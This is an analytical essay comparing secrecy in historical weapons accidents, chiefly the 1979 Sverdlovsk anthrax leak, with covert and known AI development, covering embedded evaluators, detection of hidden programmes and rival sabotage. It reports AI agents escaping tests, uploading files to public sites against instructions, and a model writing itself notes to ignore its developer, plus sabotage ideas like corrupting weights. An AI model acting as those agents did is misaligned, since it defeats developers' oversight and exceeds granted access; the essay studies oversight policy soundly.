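In early April 1979, workers at a military compound in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that the machines ran for several hours, releasing anthrax spores into the air. The Soviet figures were 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* cites another count of 77 confirmed cases and 68 deaths. The true number is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

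Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that staff noticed the missing filter within hours and told senior officers, but that nobody warned the city. Local doctors saw patients who seemed to have pneumonia, and identified anthrax after about a week, from an autopsy. A vaccination campaign began in mid-April. Antibiotics work best before symptoms appear, and some victims fell ill up to six weeks after the leak, so an anonymous telephone call on the first day could have saved many of them.

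Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. This cover story was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and animals near the city had died of it. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who heard Soviet doctors present the story in the 1980s, thought it plausible. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, acknowledged that military research had caused the outbreak.

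Yeltsin gave few details, and Meselson went to the city that summer with a team to look for evidence. Using a list of the dead that the government had drawn up to compensate their families, the researchers found relatives and survivors and asked where each victim had lived and worked. Meselson and colleagues published the results in 1994 in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. Most victims had spent their days in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military compound to the edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, just before people began to fall ill. Contaminated meat was unlikely to have caused deaths in this pattern. Tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden from the KGB also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

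### What foreign governments knew

The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975. Reports of an accident reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials did not believe this but could not disprove it.

Even a correct explanation of the accident would have revealed only one plant. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The accident had given Western governments good reason to suspect a covert programme, but they learned how large it was only ten years later, in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments protested privately to the Soviet leader,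 Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1990, but did not tell the public.

### What secrecy changed

Secrecy did not cause the missing filter at Sverdlovsk, and a vaccine factory could make the same mistake. An open laboratory might also have overlooked the lithium-7 reaction that increased Castle Bravo's yield, and any large nuclear explosion on a coral reef would have produced heavy fallout. The radio failures off Bikini could have happened on an ordinary naval exercise.

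Secrecy did more damage after the accidents than before them. It delayed treatment in Sverdlovsk and kept information from doctors in Japan, and both governments told false stories to protect their secrets. Its effect on the original errors is harder to establish. A larger group of reviewers would have been more likely to question the fallout theory, but Bravo's planners did hear criticism from colleagues who could read the secret reports. One of them, Harold Plank, reported in 1953 that debris might have fallen from the top of the 1952 test's cloud, but the planners assumed it would land too late and too thinly spread to be dangerous.

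The Soviet case was worse partly because the programme was illegal. American officials could evacuate islanders without revealing how the bomb worked, but a Soviet officer who warned the hospitals about airborne anthrax would have come close to admitting that his country had broken a treaty.

### The case for keeping secrets

Ord also describes secrets that were worth keeping. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish findings that pointed towards an atomic bomb. A French team published anyway, and a week after its second article German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission. Szilard had more success in keeping a later result secret. It concerned graphite, which can slow the neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction keeps going. German scientists had measured graphite's properties wrongly, and the secrecy kept them from learning of their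 mistake. They relied on heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply.

Secrecy protected the American programme less well. Soviet spies obtained detailed plans for the plutonium bomb, while most of the world's physicists could not examine the ignition calculation. Secrecy also slowed the Americans down. The head of their early programme filed away a crucial British report for months without showing it to his scientists, who were pursuing a type of bomb that would not have worked.

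Open programmes also have accidents. The reactor at Three Mile Island belonged to a civilian industry with a public regulator. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* includes accidents in ordinary research and with mislabelled samples, and calls Sverdlovsk the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the treaty took effect. This does not show that secret programmes are safer, because smaller accidents could easily have stayed hidden. The Sverdlovsk outbreak killed dozens of people in a large city, and there was still no official admission until 13 years later, after the Soviet Union had fallen.

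## Secret AI programmes compared with known developers

Foreign governments took another ten years to learn the real size of the programme that included the Sverdlovsk plant. A covert AI programme could also be dangerous because no outsider would be watching it. But the agents known to have broken out of tests in 2026 were running at well-known organisations, which also keep a good deal secret.

### Hidden programmes, hidden models and hidden incidents

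A hidden programme is one run in secret, while a hidden model is one that a known developer uses only internally. A hidden incident can involve a model that millions of people use, if the developer has not noticed the incident or has not told anyone about it.

A hidden AI programme might be a military project in a data centre that officially runs weather forecasts. Outsiders cannot reliably count such programmes, because they would miss any that had stayed secret.

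Hidden models are common. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was also hidden, since OpenAI never planned to release it. Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff gave a model long tasks and saw failures that none of the company's pre-deployment tests had caught. OpenAI then suspended access.

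*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes several hidden incidents, which OpenAI published on 16 September, about 11 months after the earliest one. In one, agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to public websites so that other agents could fetch it. In another, an unreleased model of the Astra family wrote instructions to itself in summaries of its work, including directions to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The public had not known about this model or its behaviour.

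OpenAI now promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will take longer, which is unfortunate because they will usually involve other organisations that may need to protect themselves. The company may send an early notice but does not promise one. Employees who think the company is wrongly keeping an incident secret can appeal to senior leadership.

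### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders now have a somewhat better, though still limited, view of hidden models. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR tested the finished model, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

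In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organisations. The terms differ considerably, according to the assessors' own announcements, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

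| Assessor | Team or duration | What it examines | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal tools and non-public data | Anthropic can remove confidential information from reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it |
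| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers only that run at first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

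The METR team that worked at Anthropic has already published results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

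*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which outsiders without METR's access could not have worked out from the public report.

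Readers still have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, which is better than removing the evidence without telling readers.

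Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its social ties to AI companies are too close, and it has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The November reports are some evidence of independence, since they contained findings that were awkward for the company. But METR still depends on Anthropic's permission and lacks the legal authority that a bank supervisor has.

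OpenAI's scheme is more restricted. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access is not comparable to an employee's.

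The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most, because one of those models caused most of the damage in July. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a warning could reach someone able to act even if the public heard nothing. But a report at the end of a six-week pilot would come too late if an agent escaped in the second week. An assessor who sees this happen should be able to call a government the same day, without waiting for the company to approve the wording.

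### Which developers are more likely to cause an emergency?

Known developers have far more computing power than a hidden programme is likely to have, and they run far more agents, so they have more chances to encounter an unexpected capability. A hidden programme has to stay small or disguise a very large data centre. However, it could start from a downloadable model or steal a better one instead of training its own from scratch, so weak security at a known company could help a hidden programme get started.

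Known developers also employ safety teams, although OpenAI had not been monitoring the tests that went wrong. A secret programme has to recruit people who can keep a secret, and few of them will be AI safety specialists. It may be better at physically disconnecting systems from the internet, because military laboratories are used to doing this. That precaution would have prevented most of the accidents of summer 2026.

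Secret programmes and known developers are both in a race. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". Officials running a secret programme may feel even more pressure, since they can follow the companies' progress and may think national survival depends on catching up. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that governments might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. By contrast, Arthur Compton reportedly set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

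Secret programmes do worst on scrutiny and warning. Hugging Face and OpenAI solved their case because each could contact the other. The victim of a secret programme's agent would have nobody to contact, and the programme's managers would have the same reason to stay silent as the officers in Sverdlovsk.

These differences can be put into a rough formula:

risk = number of programmes × yearly chance of a dangerous event at each × chance that nobody contains it.

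Suppose five known developers each have a 4% chance of a dangerous event in a year, and 10% of such events are not contained. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Together, the developers would cause an average of 5 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.02 uncontained events a year, or one every 50 years. Now suppose a single hidden programme's events escape containment 60% of the time because nobody outside is ready. The programme would add as much risk as all five known developers together if its yearly chance of an event were 0.02 / 0.60, or about 3.3%, which is slightly lower than the 4% chance for each known developer.

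The result is sensitive to every figure:

| Change to the example | Risk from known developers | Yearly event chance at which the hidden programme matches it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 3.3% |
| Known developers have a 20% event chance | 0.10 | 17% |
| Known developers fail to contain only 2% of events | 0.004 | 0.7% |
| The hidden programme has only a one in four chance of existing | 0.02 | 13% |

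The formula also treats all events as equally harmful, although a more capable model could do more damage. It cannot settle the comparison, because nobody has good figures to put into it. Its main use is to show why containment deserves attention. Halving the chance that an event escapes containment reduces the risk as much as halving the number of events, and for a hidden programme, containment may be the only factor that outsiders can influence.

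Known developers currently look like a greater source of sudden danger than secret programmes. They build the most capable models, and their hidden models were central to both the July intrusion and the cryptographic discoveries of November. These models are built with the industry's largest computing resources and receive very little outside scrutiny. The same event would probably be a worse emergency if it happened in a covert programme, but such a programme would first have to exist and get close to the frontier.

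### How to find a hidden programme

Advanced AI chips are probably the easiest thing to track, because few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, keep inventories and have chips report their location. But smuggled chips would be missing from the sales records, and a government could use openly purchased chips in a secret project.

Power use can help reveal large secret projects. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. A utility or a foreign intelligence agency could hardly miss that. A project with 5,000 chips would be harder to detect because it would draw only 7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

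Satellites can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment, but the images don't show what runs inside. Syria began building a nuclear reactor in about 2001 and disguised the building's shape. Satellites could see the building, but foreign governments confidently identified it as a reactor only in 2007, with the help of photographs taken inside. Human sources were also decisive in exposing other secret programmes, including the Soviet biological weapons programme. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

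The chance that somebody talks grows with the size of the staff. If each person has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, there is a 26% chance that at least one of 30 people will, and a 95% chance with 300. These estimates are too high for a police state. The Soviet programme kept tens of thousands of people quiet for years, though many of them probably did not know its purpose. AI may also weaken this safeguard. If models do much of the research, as they increasingly do at Anthropic, a secret programme needs fewer people who could reveal it.

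Suppose, again with invented figures, that chip records have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden programme in a given year, satellite images 20% and informants 15%. If the methods work independently, the chance that all three miss the programme that year is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 48%. The chance that it stays hidden for three years is 0.48 cubed, or about 11%.

Independence is doubtful, because a small programme is hard to find by any method. If half of all hidden programmes are large, with an 80% chance of discovery each year, and half are small, with a 25% chance, about 48% still go undetected in the first year, as before. But after three years 21% remain hidden, instead of the 11% that independence would give, and nearly all of those are small. A programme that has escaped notice for two years is probably small, so the third year's search is less likely to succeed than the first.

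More searching also produces false alarms. Suppose one in 100 suspicious data centres contains a secret programme, and a check flags half of the data centres that have one and 5% of those that don't. Only about one in 11 flagged data centres would then contain a secret programme. Such a result justifies a closer look or a request for an inspection, but not an attack.

### Would rivals sabotage a dangerous project?

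Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to attack each other's AI projects, and argue that this threat could keep everyone safer. If a state tries to build an AI far superior to any human, its rivals will be in danger if it loses control of the AI and at its mercy if it doesn't, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues also think that stopping it would be fairly easy. Rivals could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model's weights. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, bomb the data centre, or threaten something unrelated to AI. Defence would be much harder. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave the data centre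 open to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understands this should expect to fail, and so should not try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists.

The argument is strongest for a huge, visible project, such as the desert compound that some Americans have proposed as a new Manhattan Project. It is much weaker for a hidden one, because nobody can sabotage a project they have not found. With the detection chances in the first example above, rivals have about a 6% chance of discovering the project each month. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves consider the possibility that AI could compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a project would make ten months' progress for each month in which its rivals had only that 6% chance of finding it.

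The threat also has to be clear, and secret sabotage is ambiguous. Training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider useful cover for an attacker. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing about its rivals' resolve, and a genuine fault may lead a government to retaliate against an innocent country. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how escalatory each action is, which would help more with open attacks than with hidden ones. It is also unclear which project should provoke an attack, since ordinary companies train larger models all the time.

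Sabotage could cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Someone who corrupts a model's training to make it perform badly might instead make it less reliable in ways its developer does not notice. An attack might also disable the monitoring but leave the model running. After an attack, the developer may skip safety tests to make up lost time. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran later installed many more.

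The best argument on the other side is that the threat of sabotage would push governments towards openness. A state that wants to protect its ordinary data centres has a reason to let inspectors confirm that nothing dangerous is happening there, and AI tools might one day check a project without revealing its secrets. This could work between governments that mainly want reassurance, but a government that wants to win has an incentive to build something smaller and hide it.

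### Rules that encourage hiding

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty to stop dangerous AI development would hold without a way to verify compliance, because each side would fear that the other was still working in secret and would continue its own work.

Some rules would still reduce the total risk even if they might lead to new hidden programmes. In the earlier example, five known developers produce a risk of 0.02 a year, and each hidden programme, with an event chance of 3.3%, adds another 0.02. A rule that halved the risk from the known developers would make the world safer unless it was more likely than not to create a new hidden programme. A company would find it difficult to hide because it needs customers, investors, thousands of chips and staff who can change jobs. A government can hide a programme much more easily, but few national laws would bind its secret services anyway.

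Companies are more likely to respond to strict rules by hiding models and incidents. If a law applies only once a model goes on sale, as the AI Kill Switch Act does, a developer can avoid it by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Rules on testing, security and reporting should therefore begin during training, and outside assessors should be able to report on models that the public cannot use.

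If reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in lost business, and outsiders have a one in three chance of discovering it otherwise, hiding it is cheaper on average unless the fine for hiding it exceeds $30 million. Lawmakers can raise that fine, but they can also make reporting less costly.
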